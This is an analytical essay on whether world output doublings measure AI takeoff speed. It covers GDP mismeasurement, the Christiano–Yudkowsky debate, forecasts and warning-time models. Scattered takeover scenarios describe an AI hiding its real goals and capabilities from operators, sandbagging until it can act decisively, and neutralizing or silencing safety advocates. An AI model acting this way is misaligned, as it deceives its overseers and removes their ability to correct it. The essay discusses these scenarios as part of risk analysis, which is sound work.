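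Little of the improvement in AI appears in GDP, partly because businesses buy most AI services to produce something else, and GDP counts only final products. Suppose a law firm uses AI to draft a contract that it sells for $5,000. If the AI becomes 16 times better at the same price and the firm still sells the same contract for $5,000, real GDP doesn't change. The improvement counts only when it leads to more, better or cheaper final products.

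To make the sector visible, Korinek and McKelvey propose "AI GDP", which treats all data centers and AI laboratories as if they were on their own island, importing electricity and human labor and exporting AI services. The island's GDP is what it produces minus what it imports. AI GDP was about $250 billion in 2025, similar to the revenue of US passenger airlines. Adjusted for quality, it grew by about 2,600% a year.

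These figures are a much better measure of what AI can do than of what it is worth. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that benchmark scores may not translate into economic value, that the even split between training and running models rests on anecdotal evidence, and that they know little about AI companies' profit margins. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI?* (2026) adds that extra speed and power may be worth much less to users beyond a certain point. Quality-adjusted output that is 2,000% higher needn't bring users 2,000% more value, because some may already have been satisfied with the old model's answers.

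As an upper bound, Korinek and McKelvey calculate that real US GDP growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025 if all the quality improvements had passed straight into final output. They think today's error is far too small to change the headline figures much. Even at the upper bound, US growth would have been perhaps 6 or 7% in 2025, and output would take ten years or more to double at that rate. But the bound doubled in one year, and if it kept doubling, it would reach 16 points in 2027. Whether the US was on course to double its output in four years would then depend almost entirely on how statisticians adjusted for quality.

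Korinek and McKelvey expect the error to matter more if AI starts to replace workers. Better chips and free websites mainly helped people do things, so human time limited their effect on the economy. Once AI can do a job alone, buyers compare its price with a human wage, so the price no longer has to follow that of last year's AI. AI prices might then fall more slowly, and growth that GDP had barely recorded could show up in it abruptly.

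GDP could also miss an AI boom because it counts consumption by people but not by AI systems. Korinek's *Comments on GWP Growth*, a review of Davidson's growth report, calls GDP "anthropocentric" because final goods are those that people consume or that add to the capital stock. GDP therefore treats a worker's food as a final good but an AI system's electricity as an intermediate one. If AI systems bid up the price of energy, real GDP for humans might even fall.

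In that review, humans and AIs live on two islands that trade with each other. The humans sell oil and buy excellent services, but these services are only a small part of what they consume, and they too pay more for oil. Human GDP grows modestly while AI GDP nearly doubles every year. Korinek considers an AI takeoff with a relatively stagnant human economy one of the central scenarios.

Investment weakens this argument. New data centers are capital goods, so they count toward ordinary GDP even if they only serve other machines. If an AI economy kept doubling its stock of data centers, power stations and robots, GDP would include this investment as long as statisticians could observe it. For human GDP to stagnate during such a boom, the AI economy would have to improve mainly through software, or its building costs would have to fall so fast that investment remained a small share of spending.

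### What this means for the doubling test

Many of these problems are ordinary measurement errors. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026), who work at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, say that little is known about the production of AI and that better surveys and a separate set of AI accounts could fix this. Better price indexes could record quality improvements sooner, although agencies would still have to decide how much those improvements are worth to buyers. To value free products, researchers can ask people how much money they would accept to give them up.

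Real GDP could greatly understate growth that comes from free or very cheap goods. A commenter on *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* imagines a pill that adds 30 years of healthy life and sells for almost nothing from the start. The pill would add little to GDP, and measured output might even fall because the pill would wipe out much of the health-care industry. Adding what people would have been willing to pay for it would largely correct this.

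Real GDP depends on the order of events because of the way it combines goods, so better data can't fix that. Surveys also wouldn't settle whether electricity used by an AI should count as consumption, because that is a decision about whose economy GDP is supposed to measure.

Measurement errors can change whether a takeoff counts as fast or slow, even if they eventually disappear. Suppose AI has been raising useful output for several years, but statistical offices miss most of the increase until AI begins to replace workers on a large scale. The official series might then contain no four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling, so the takeoff would count as fast even though the actual change was gradual. If the offices later revised the earlier years upward, the same takeoff could count as slow.

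The choice of index can have an even larger effect. Whelan (2000), in *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*, calculated US growth in 1998 at the fixed prices of several earlier years:

| Prices used | US growth in 1998 |
| --- | --- |
| 1995 | 4.5% |
| 1990 | 6.5% |
| 1980 | 18.8% |
| 1970 | 37.4% |

All four figures describe the same goods in the same year. Measured at 1980 prices, the US economy was growing almost exactly fast enough to double in four years, and at 1970 prices its growth was explosive. Computers explain most of the difference, because they were extremely expensive in 1970 and Americans bought vast amounts of computing power in 1998. For this reason, the US government had stopped using fixed prices for its headline figures in 1996. The chain-weighted growth rate for 1998 was just under 4%.

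Trammell argues that a fixed-price index wouldn't reliably show how strange the future will look to people today, because it can rise enormously for trivial reasons. If someone turned the oceans into orange juice, output at today's prices would be astronomical, but the economy wouldn't have changed much. Chain-weighting ignores most of the juice, which is surely right. He tentatively grants that real GDP may not be a bad guide to how fast the world seems to be changing, if people's attention to things is roughly proportional to their spending on them. That is fairly close to what Christiano wanted from the doubling test, so chain-weighted output is still a better choice than output at fixed prices.

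The same difficulty affects forecasts based on the growth of AI output. Korinek and McKelvey's figures imply that AI output grows 2.4-fold a year measured by spending, 3.1-fold by physical computing and 24-fold after adjustment for quality. The threshold in Christiano's replacement model is about threefold, so the same two years of data point to a slow takeoff, a borderline case or a very fast takeoff, depending on the measure. The model should use growth in the value of human work that AI could replace, but none of these series measures that. Spending probably understates it when prices are falling this fast, and the quality-adjusted figure almost certainly overstates it.

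A bet on the doubling test should therefore specify chain-weighted output and say whether later revisions count, because revising annual growth by a few percentage points could change whether the data show output doubling in four years.

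## Whether catastrophe could come before output accelerates

Even perfect output figures would be a poor warning if people lost control of AI before growth picked up. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo calls this reasonably likely in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, an essay published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group.

Kokotajlo is mainly concerned with the point of no return, the day people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. That day may look uneventful. Suppose a misaligned AI, meaning one with goals its developers didn't intend, eventually seizes power with advanced weapons. The point of no return might be the day the developers deployed it, the day they finished training it, or a date years earlier when weaker systems had already changed the course of events for the worse. He expects people to lose influence over an extended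 period rather than in a single day.

In a comment on the forum version, *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, he defines accelerated growth as 9% a year or more. Output growing at 9% doubles in about eight years, so a point of no return that precedes such growth also precedes any four-year doubling.

### One cause, two effects

Kokotajlo treats faster growth and the point of no return as separate effects of progress in AI. Growth could accelerate for another reason, such as fusion power or space mining, but he considers this unlikely within twenty years. So world output should accelerate some time after AI gains the abilities needed for faster growth. The point of no return should come some time after AI gains a catastrophic capability, one that could cause a worldwide disaster or a lasting loss of human control.

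The two sets of abilities may arrive at different times, and each may take a different time to have its effect. The point of no return comes first if

C + c < G + g,

where C is the date of the catastrophic capability, G is the date of the abilities that growth requires, and c and g are the delays that follow. Suppose AI gains the economic abilities in 2030 but needs four years to speed up world output, and gains a catastrophic capability in 2032 that takes effect within a year. The point of no return then comes in 2033 and the acceleration in 2034, even though the economic abilities arrived two years earlier.

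Kokotajlo thinks the burden of proof is on anyone who expects the two effects to arrive together, since they have to argue that both the abilities and the delays are similar. He also argues that if all the important skills arrive at about the same time, AI goes from doing almost nothing important to doing everything, which is the classic fast takeoff, and output data come too late to help. If the skills arrive separately, the dangerous ones could come before or after the profitable ones.

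He doesn't claim to know the order, and thinks the point of no return could also coincide with faster growth or come years after it. The argument shows that output is an unreliable warning, but concluding that the warning will probably come too late requires further reasons.

### Why the point of no return may come first

Catastrophe could come before output accelerates partly because new abilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. AI probably has to do many jobs more cheaply than people to speed up the whole economy, but a single very capable system could be worth running as the source of a political faction's power even if it cost a million dollars a day.

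Recent prices suggest that this gap would be fairly short. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that a dollar buys about 16 times as much quality-adjusted AI output as it did a year earlier. At that pace, a system that costs a million dollars a day would cost about $62,500 a day after one year and less than $250 after three, though a lot could still go wrong in those three years.

Another reason is that economies change slowly. Companies have to design new products and robots, test them, build factories and chip plants, and compete with established firms that have already paid their fixed costs. Political and military takeovers can be quicker. Kokotajlo gives the example of Hernán Cortés, who conquered Mexico in two years, but concedes that many wars take longer.

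Matthew Barnett, commenting on the forum version, adds that a major technology can reduce growth at first. He quotes a textbook in which the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt explain that steam engines, electric dynamos and computers required costly restructuring before they brought benefits. Christiano disagrees about how long this delay would last with AI. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano expects AI products to have far shorter development cycles than earlier products, so companies could deploy a system widely in the months or years before a much better one replaced it.

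Kokotajlo also thinks that a misaligned AI might only need to neutralize the people who could stop it, rather than conquer anyone, because its position would then improve with time. For example, if its developers used a flawed safety method, the AI could support the many respected people who already believed the method had worked. Competition among several misaligned AIs might not protect people either, because the AIs could share an interest in silencing safety advocates. European empires similarly conquered much of the world while fighting each other.

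When Kokotajlo wrote the essay, he could describe the opposition as a tiny group of researchers and bloggers. Concern about AI is much more widespread in 2026, so neutralizing the opposition should be harder. It may still be easier than reorganizing the world economy, especially if most concerned people have no say in what an AI company does.

In several of his other scenarios, no AI seizes power. A company or government that dismisses the risk could use its newest systems to win the argument about whether to continue. Superpowers could keep their best AI research secret, so that little of it reached the market. Persuasion tools could damage public reasoning until people could no longer agree on how to make AI safe. Destructive tools could spread to people who use them, deliberately or by accident.

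Kokotajlo claims that dozens of actors can already cause an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity or its prospects, while none can accelerate world growth. "Dozens" seems too high, since only nine countries have nuclear weapons and it's doubtful that a nuclear war would kill everyone. But a single government can surely do more damage in a day than it can add to world output in a decade.

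He also describes a possible "sonic boom" in research tools, in which AI tools help researchers build better tools so quickly that several generations exist before the first has had time to raise world growth. Catastrophe could then come before growth accelerates if even one of those generations includes a catastrophic capability that takes effect quickly.

### Two takeoffs the doubling test gets wrong

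Kokotajlo would define takeoff speed by how the world looks in the period before the first major point of no return. He calls a takeoff slower to the extent that five conditions hold:

- Smaller AI failures serve as warnings before a catastrophic one.
- The important AI systems differ from each other, and aren't all adapted from the same trained model.
- Many people are seriously worried about AI.
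- Many developers are making progress, not just a few projects.
- The world is already changing rapidly and strangely.

He then describes a takeoff that is slow in this sense but fast by the doubling test. Companies invent robots and self-driving cars years before AI gains a catastrophic capability, but these inventions take several years to affect world output. Weaker AI is already very profitable, people are alarmed, and there have been plenty of warnings. Then someone builds a much more capable AI that hides its real goals and quickly neutralizes its opponents. Soon afterwards it improves itself so fast that growth jumps from 3% to 300% a year without passing through 30%, so output never has a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling.

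In the opposite scenario, a government takes over the country's major computing centers and works with a leading company to build a huge AI. The system thinks as well as a person but costs $10,000 per hour of thought. It is worse than people at handling objects but better at predicting human behavior. It soon neutralizes its opposition, and the point of no return passes with little warning. But the AI is too expensive to transform the economy, and it has to work around a shortage of computers and the safeguards that officials imposed on it. World output therefore doubles in four years before it doubles in one, so the takeoff counts as slow under the doubling test.

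The first scenario is easier to believe. At Korinek and McKelvey's rate of improvement, the government's AI would cost about $40 an hour after two years, so expense alone wouldn't hold back the economy for long. Passing the doubling test would require factories, computers and the remaining safeguards to be the main limits on growth. That could happen, but only if an AI clever enough to defeat its human opponents couldn't get around those limits for several years.

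Kokotajlo accepts that his five conditions are less precise than a doubling time. He prefers a vague definition of the right thing to a precise definition of the wrong one, which is reasonable for planning but doesn't help settle a bet. When an imagined objector suggests the stock-market value of AI companies as a compromise, he calls it a significantly better proxy than world output. Investors can raise a company's value as soon as they expect large profits, even before new factories are built. But they may expect profits that never arrive, and they would not know about a dangerous system that a laboratory kept secret.

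### Did European conquest come before faster growth?

Kokotajlo's historical precedent is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans from ports and forts along the coasts of Africa and Asia. In his view, it was unclear in 1000 AD which culture would dominate the world, but by 1700 people outside Europe could do little to change the outcome. Yet in the data behind Roodman's model, world output in 1700 seems to be on the path it had followed since antiquity. Growth only picked up strongly around 1850.

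Christiano once compared slow takeoff to an Industrial Revolution that happens 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo says that if the comparison holds, something like the colonial conquests should happen before growth accelerates.

Christiano objected that growth had already accelerated by 1700. He used population figures, which should roughly track output in a period when income per person changed little:

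| Period | UK population growth per year | Spain | World |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1000–1500 | 0.14% | 0.11% | 0.09% |
| 1500–1700 | 0.39% | 0.13% | 0.18% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.76% | 0.28% | 0.41% |

Even 0.14% a year was fast by earlier standards. Over the 6,000 years before 1000 AD, that rate would have multiplied the population about 4,000-fold, while the usual estimates are closer to 50-fold. British growth almost tripled in the two centuries after 1500, while growth in Spain, which conquered far more territory in that period, barely changed.

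Kokotajlo agreed that output in the most advanced countries is a better measure than world output, because growth should accelerate there first, but he thought most of his argument would still work with that measure. He had chosen 1700 as the date when an observer might first notice a new era of growth, and he thought the point of no return had already passed by then. In his series, world output grew 0.40% a year in the half-century before 1700. The only higher earlier figure is 0.47% for 1350, which he discounts as recovery from various disasters.

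Christiano then converted the example to a modern timescale, comparing it to US output doubling in 15 years and then again in 7, with observers recognizing the change only at the end of the seven-year doubling. Christiano said this wouldn't surprise him, so he wasn't sure they really disagreed. Kokotajlo conceded that the precedent gave less support than he had thought for a gap between faster growth and the point of no return. He had already warned in the essay against relying heavily on such analogies.

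The exchange does show a weakness of using the world total. In 1700 the United Kingdom had about 1.4% of the world's people, so even very fast growth there would hardly have changed world output growth. If AI first speeds up growth in one or two countries, the change will appear in national figures well before it appears in global ones.

### Christiano's case for early economic impact

Christiano's argument for slow takeoff has two premises. The first is that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. The second is that the slightly worse AI would already transform the world, bringing growth almost as fast and military power almost as great as the better one would. Together, these premises imply that the economy changes radically before AI reaches its most dangerous level.

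Christiano supports the premises with an argument about incentives. Suppose a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, another company could have raised half as much to train an AI that would merely transform the world, and it would have made enormous profits in the meantime. Investors therefore have a strong reason to pay for the weaker system first. He thinks technology has usually developed this way, and that nuclear weapons are the biggest exception.

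In the 2021 exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano, Christiano applied the same reasoning to dangerous abilities. He argued that if the final system could improve itself to superintelligence in a day, a system that existed years earlier could have done it in a month, and so would have reached superintelligence first. He expects that by the time AI is that powerful, AI revenue will probably be in the trillions of dollars, and Google and its peers will make up 10 to 20% of the US economy. He also thinks world output will very likely grow by 10% in some year "before doom".

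Christiano thinks he would be wrong, and an abrupt takeoff very likely, if people were unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research and then one day became willing. A long ban on automated research could have this effect if AI kept improving in other ways. A rapid rise in research spending, from $100 billion in total to $1 trillion in a single year, would also bring his view closer to Yudkowsky's.

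Kokotajlo considers another objection to his argument, that some growth should come before a point of no return because there are many more ways for AI to be economically useful than to cause one. He replies that a few useful applications wouldn't be enough to accelerate world output. AI would have to automate an unusually large share of human tasks, perhaps 30%, and by then it might also have automated the tasks needed for one of the routes to catastrophe.

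Whether catastrophe could come first depends partly on how many tasks it requires. Suppose AI has automated a random 30% of tasks, and there are 20 separate routes to catastrophe. If each route requires three tasks, AI has a 2.7% chance (0.3³) of being able to complete a given route, and about a 42% chance of being able to complete at least one of the 20. If each route requires ten tasks, the chance for at least one route falls to about 0.01%. The weak links that limit economic growth can therefore limit a takeover too, because a plan may fail at the one step that AI does badly.

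AI doesn't learn tasks at random, though. It has learned programming and persuasion, which would be useful for many routes to catastrophe, much faster than plumbing. People can also do the steps AI can't, either because the AI persuaded them or because the plan was theirs. So Kokotajlo's reply is plausible for a catastrophe that relies on computers and human helpers, but weaker for one in which AI has to run its own factories.

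### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky accepts that some earlier system will have most of the final system's technology, but he denies that it must have had even a tenth of the impact. Chimpanzees, he says, have at least 95% of the brain technology that humans have, but nothing like 10% of humans' effect on the environment. He also says that no cryptocurrency came out a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

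The strategic situation can also change abruptly while the technology improves smoothly. An AI that can hide only 95% of what it is doing from its operators has a reason to wait until it can hide everything, because they would probably catch it if it acted sooner. Astral Codex Ten describes how an AI that expects to be able to build a decisive weapon in a year might pretend to be less capable until then. Meanwhile, the economy would grow more slowly than the AI's real abilities allow, so growth could look disappointing just before a catastrophe.

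Christiano answers the chimpanzee example by pointing out that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology. AI companies do select for usefulness, so they should find any easy change that makes their systems much more useful. Astral Codex Ten compares chimpanzees to a company that makes excellent products but forgot to set up a sales department. Its sales would jump once it added one, but few companies go long without one.

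Astral Codex Ten also tries to put the example on an AI timescale. Seven million years separate chimpanzees from humans, and complex animals appeared 500 million years ago. The same proportion of AI's history since 1955 is about one year, which is too short for chimpanzee-level AI to double the economy before human-level AI arrives. Astral Codex Ten calls this comparison very forced and concludes that the chimpanzee example shouldn't count for much. That seems fair, since nobody knows whether AI will have a chimpanzee-like stage.

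Yudkowsky's argument about regulation is more relevant to output. He believes people can already design a vaccine in a day and that the rest of the delay is bureaucratic, so an AI that designed one in an hour would barely shorten the delay. He also blames regulation for most of the cost of airplanes and for the shortage of new houses. He expects these barriers to prevent improvements from raising world output above its trend until an AI is powerful enough to ignore them.

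Christiano thinks some governments might refuse to let AI build things, but doubts that every government would. He lists factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors and mining equipment as industries with room to grow. Yudkowsky replies that the developed countries tend to make the same regulatory mistakes. The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether a few permissive countries would be enough. They might be enough for an early rise in world output if they were large or could attract a lot of investment, but a four-year doubling would need a much broader boom.

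Yudkowsky can imagine being wrong about growth. Fairly crude AI might flood social media with persuasive messages until several rich countries opened their borders and allowed more housing, which he thinks could double world output in four years. He still expects AI to kill everyone afterwards, so for him a slow takeoff by the doubling test would be little evidence of whether people survive.

### How many things have to go right for a slow takeoff?

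Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains why Yudkowsky would consider a slow takeoff unlikely. On Bensinger's account, several things would all have to be true:

- AI capable of doubling output in four years is possible before the world ends.
- That AI doesn't lead to superintelligence in under four years.
- Superintelligence doesn't arrive by some other route during those years.
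- Researchers choose to develop the weaker AI early enough.
- Businesses then use it for large gains in many industries.
- Regulators let them.

The six conditions aren't independent, because an AI good enough to double output gives businesses a strong reason to use it and governments a strong reason to allow it. If each condition had an 80% chance, the chance that all six held would therefore be higher than the 26% that independence would imply. The four-year periods in the list are also too long, since two years of 50% growth are enough to pass the doubling test.

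Bensinger also requires a one-year doubling to happen at some point, but on the most natural reading of the test, a slow takeoff doesn't need one.

Listing the conditions a forecast depends on can make almost any detailed forecast look improbable. Yudkowsky's own scenario requires that AI reach a catastrophic capability, that earlier systems have little economic effect, and that people fail to stop the final one. Such a list is more useful for locating a disagreement than for calculating a probability. Christiano and Yudkowsky differ most about how long weaker AI would exist before superintelligence and whether businesses and regulators would let it spread in that time.

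### Less time for weaker AI to spread

A newer argument for fast takeoff relies on timing rather than a sudden jump in ability. In a discussion of OpenAI's o3 model, announced in December 2024, one forum participant predicted that superintelligence would double world output in a year or less. If so, a slow takeoff requires weaker systems to double output first. If superintelligence is only a few years away, those systems have little time to do so, so faster AI progress makes a fast takeoff more likely.

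Suppose superintelligence starts a one-year doubling of world output at the beginning of 2030. For a four-year doubling to come first, output must at least double between the end of 2025 and the end of 2029. The IMF expects growth of 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, so growth would have to average 37% a year in 2028 and 2029. If the one-year doubling starts at the beginning of 2037 instead, output has to grow by an average of 19% a year from 2033 to 2036, and weaker AI has seven more years to spread.

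In a reply in the same discussion, the writer estimates that the outcome is close to the boundary, using Nvidia's stock-market value as a very loose proxy for the wealth that AI has created. If that value keeps doubling or tripling every year, a four-year doubling of output should come just before the first one-year doubling, but not if it quadruples every year. The writer admits that the measure is wrong and the math probably is too, but the result is close to the threefold threshold in Christiano's model of AI output.

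Another participant would accept a two-to-one bet against Christiano's predictions, because developers are scaling up AI much faster than AI is producing economic value. If automated research speeds up development further, the gap could widen.

The timing argument assumes that superintelligence would accelerate world output almost immediately. But Kokotajlo's reasons for expecting a delay before growth accelerates may also apply to superintelligence, which might need years to build factories, power stations and robots. If growth then rose gradually, a four-year doubling could still come before a one-year doubling, even though superintelligence already existed. Short timelines therefore favor a fast takeoff only if superintelligence can expand physical production much faster than people can.

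The four-year doubling wouldn't help much with safety, because it would come after AI had gained a catastrophic capability, as in Kokotajlo's scenario with the $10,000-an-hour system. People would have had no more time with weaker AI than in a fast takeoff.

Kokotajlo (2026) plans to update his group's forecasts of AI timelines and takeoff speeds together, tentatively every quarter. Updating them together makes sense if the timing argument is right, because any change in the expected date of superintelligence then also changes the chance of a four-year doubling.

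### Which premises can recent evidence test?

AI revenue is one test of Christiano's premise that weaker systems will be valuable. In 2021 he guessed that Codex, OpenAI's early programming assistant, would quickly reach a revenue somewhere under $10 million a year and then double annually. Even starting from $10 million in 2021, annual doubling gives $320 million in 2026. By July 2026, the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic had reached $100 billion. If programming tools brought in even 1% of that, or $1 billion, they exceeded his guess.

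Regulation hasn't kept AI companies from earning a lot of money. But Yudkowsky had described programming tools as relatively unregulated, and in 2021 he could imagine AI companions becoming a $100 billion industry within ten years. AI revenue in the trillions, which he called "pretty darn prohibited", would conflict much more with his view, so it would be a better test of their disagreement. If revenue keeps tripling each year, it will pass $1 trillion around August 2028.

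World growth is evidence about the premise that a slightly worse AI has nearly as large an impact as a better one. So far, neither the IMF's forecasts nor the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's indicators clearly show a large impact from AI. But AI has already changed AI development, and it writes much of the code at Anthropic. This evidence fits Kokotajlo's claim that AI can affect research long before it affects total output. It doesn't favor his claim much over Christiano's replacement model, though, because growth in that model also looks ordinary until AI output approaches human output.

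Rapidly falling prices support one part of Kokotajlo's argument, since a new ability does seem to be expensive at first, but weaken another, since ordinary businesses can soon afford it. The remaining delay is the time businesses need to reorganize their work, build equipment and get approval. There is hardly any evidence about the corresponding delay between a catastrophic capability and a point of no return, only analogies such as Cortés's two years in Mexico.

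Cotra, who defined transformative AI by its effect on growth, is also worried about what happens inside AI companies before the rest of the economy changes. In an October 2025 interview with Wiblin, she argued that society may be approaching a period when AI automates AI research and progress accelerates dramatically. She wants better early warning systems and transparency requirements for AI companies. Measures of how much research AI is doing could be used to detect this acceleration before it shows up in output, but outsiders can use them only if the companies disclose them.

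## What observing a fast doubling would tell a forecaster

Forecasters disagree so much about output doublings that a fast one would surprise some of them far more than others. In spring 2025, 221 Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling at 57%, and the figure was the same that autumn. Metaculus' *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022) had a forecast of 61%, from only 45 people. WilliamKiely (2020), in *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles*, asked whether a four-year doubling will happen before 2050, and 92 forecasters put the chance at 43%. An earlier Metaculus forecast on the same question, from 91 forecasters, was 34%.

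Taken literally, these numbers are inconsistent. The question about the order of doublings is also due to resolve in 2050, so the probability that a four-year doubling comes first should be no higher than the 43% probability that one happens by then. Forecasters probably answered 57% on the assumption that a takeoff happens. In that case, multiplying the two figures gives about a 25% chance of a slow takeoff by 2050, which leaves an 18% chance of a fast one and a 57% chance of neither.

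A 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute produced much lower odds. Over four months, 80 superforecasters (generalists with strong track records) and 89 experts made forecasts about catastrophic risks. Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports that the superforecasters gave a 3.75% chance, and the experts a 16% chance, that by 2070 world output in some year will exceed 115% of its highest earlier level. Output that doubles in four years from a previous peak must pass this threshold in at least one of those years, so the chance of such a doubling by 2070 should be lower still.

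The superforecasters' figures deserve less weight now. They stopped updating in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, and expected the largest AI training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, when Epoch AI's estimate for 2023 was already $60 million. They also gave the same growth threshold a 2.75% chance by 2100, which is inconsistent with their higher figure for a shorter period. An Epoch model that predicts transformative AI from trends in spending and algorithms gave it a 53% chance by 2070, even with the superforecasters' inputs. That output isn't anyone's considered view, but the gap suggests that the superforecasters had doubts beyond the pace of AI spending.

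Several people in the 2021 debate over Christiano's essay published odds too. Christiano gave about 30% to a fast takeoff and 10–20% to the more abrupt kind of future that Yudkowsky describes. Kokotajlo gave 70% to fast takeoff in the intuitive sense and 85% by the doubling test. Bensinger thought Yudkowsky would put slow takeoff far below 30%, and another participant guessed 5%. If a four-year doubling came first, it would therefore be strong evidence for the views that gave slow takeoff higher odds. Someone who had considered Christiano's and Kokotajlo's 2021 odds equally credible should afterwards favor Christiano's by almost five to one.

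### Risk conditional on the order of doublings

Respondents to an online poll in November 2020 estimated the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe if a four-year doubling of world output comes first, and if a one-year doubling comes first. The original questions mistakenly referred to a doubling of GDP growth, which would only require growth to rise from 3% to 6%. The organizers added corrected questions after a reader noticed the error.

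The two conditional risks have to agree with a person's overall estimate:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | slow) × P(slow) + P(catastrophe | fast) × P(fast).

People find this hard to do by intuition. One participant's intuitive answer for the fast case was 41%, but their other answers implied 47.6%. Suppose someone puts the overall risk at 40%, the risk in a fast takeoff at 50% and the chance of a slow takeoff at 57%. These estimates imply a risk of about 32% in a slow takeoff, so seeing the four-year doubling come first would lower their estimate by only about 8 percentage points.

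The update would be much larger for another participant, who put a lot of probability on AI killing everyone before output could rise that fast. Surviving even a few years alongside AI able to double output would suggest to them that things were not as bad as they had thought. The growth itself wouldn't have made anyone safer, but it would have ruled out the scenarios in which AI killed everyone first.

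### What a completed four-year doubling would establish

If world output doubled in four years without a slump beforehand, AI able to do much of the world's work would almost certainly be in wide use. In Christiano's replacement model, AI produces slightly more than people do by the time the four-year doubling is complete. If AI and people instead make each other more productive, as in the complementary formula used earlier, and AI output triples every year, AI work worth about a quarter of human output is enough for a four-year doubling. Even that is far more than a few laboratories could produce by using AI internally.

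A one-year doubling wouldn't have to follow. In Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow*, 166 forecasters gave a 59% chance that growth would reach at least 30% in any of the 15 years after human-level AI. That leaves a 41% chance that growth stays below 30% throughout that period, and a one-year doubling requires 100%.

Nor would the doubling show that catastrophic capability was still ahead. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson's odds for the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them are:

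| Length of takeoff | Probability, if human-level AI arrives by 2100 |
| --- | --- |
| Under 3 months | about 10% |
| Under 1 year | about 25% |
| Under 3 years | about 50% |
| Under 10 years | about 80% |

He says these numbers are still in flux, especially the first. But they imply an even chance of AI going from a fifth of cognitive tasks to all of them in less time than a four-year doubling takes. He also expects AI to automate AI research before the wider economy, so the most capable systems could be well ahead of what the output figures suggest.

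In Metaculus' *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed*, 63 forecasters estimated the gap between human-level AI and the first year in which world output is 25% higher than in every previous year. Their median was about four years, and the middle half of the distribution ran from −1.9 to 14.8 years. If positive numbers mean that the growth comes later, which seems the natural reading, these forecasters expect human-level AI to exist for several years before growth is that fast. On Kokotajlo's argument, the point of no return could also have passed by then.

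The doubling would show that people had lived with economically important AI for some time, but not that they had used the time to prepare. They could have neglected safety research throughout. A long boom might make AI harder to restrict, because governments would come to rely on the tax revenue and many more people would have their savings in AI companies.

### How much warning the figures would give

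Suppose a forecaster watches only world output and wants to know how long remains before the first one-year doubling begins. In the replacement model, with H for human output, A for AI output and r for its yearly growth factor, AI adds (r − 1)A / (H + A) to total growth over the next year. Setting this equal to x gives the level of AI output at which AI first adds that much growth. From there until A reaches H / (r − 2), when the one-year doubling begins, takes

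t = ln[(r − 1 − x) / (x(r − 2))] / ln r.

For one extra percentage point (x = 0.01), that is 4.8 years if AI output triples every year, 3.6 if it quadruples and 2.1 if it grows tenfold.

One extra percentage point of growth would be easy to overlook, though, because it would only raise growth from about 3% to 4%, and the IMF puts growth in 2022 at 3.8%. Growth above anything on record would be a clearer signal. Trading Economics' *World Full Year GDP Growth* gives an average of 3.46% from 1961 to 2024, with a maximum of 6.6% in 1964. The World Bank also put growth in 1973 at 6.6%, according to Fox Business' *Global economy poised for strongest post-recession growth in 80 years* (2021). Growth of 7% would therefore be a record for the past six decades, and AI would have to add about four points to reach it.

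The next table shows by how many years each signal would precede the first one-year doubling. For the two growth signals, the count starts at the beginning of the year in which AI adds that much growth.

| Yearly growth in AI output | One extra point | Four extra points | Four-year doubling complete |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5-fold | 6.2 | 4.7 | 0.7 |
| 3-fold | 4.8 | 3.5 | not before |
| 4-fold | 3.6 | 2.6 | not before |
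| 10-fold | 2.1 | 1.4 | not before |

Recent revenue figures don't establish which row of the table to use. OpenAI's revenue grew by 200–300% in 2025 and Anthropic's by around 800%, according to *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*. Anthropic's then tripled in one quarter of 2026. Some of Anthropic's growth in 2025 may have come from catching up with a larger company. Still, a forecaster who plans on five years of warning is relying on the slower rows.

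These figures overstate how much warning a forecaster would get, because nobody can know a year's growth until the year is over, and publication takes longer still. The World Bank's growth series, republished in Our World in Data's *GDP growth (annual %)* (2026), still ended in 2024 in the January edition and reached 2025 in the July 2026 edition. The IMF is somewhat quicker and had a 2025 figure in its April 2026 tables.

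Allowing half a year for publication, a forecaster should subtract a year and a half from the warning each growth signal gives. The figure for the first year of 7% growth would then be published two years before the one-year doubling begins if AI output triples every year, about 13 months before if it quadruples, and just as the doubling begins if it grows tenfold. The warning could be up to a year shorter, because annual figures cover calendar years and growth might pass 7% mid-year. Quarterly figures from large economies would recover some of this lost time.

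The completed four-year doubling is a far worse signal in this model. Even at 2.5-fold growth, it finishes only about eight months before the one-year doubling begins, and most of that time would pass before anyone published the output figures.

Growth that accelerates more smoothly leaves a forecaster more time. On a hyperbolic path with B = 1, close to Christiano's 2017 sketch, the four-year doubling ends two years before the one-year doubling begins. With Roodman's estimate of 0.55, the gap is about five and a half years. But with B = 1, the first year of growth above 7% begins 13 years before the one-year doubling, so a forecaster who waited for the four-year doubling to end would have ignored about a decade of record growth.

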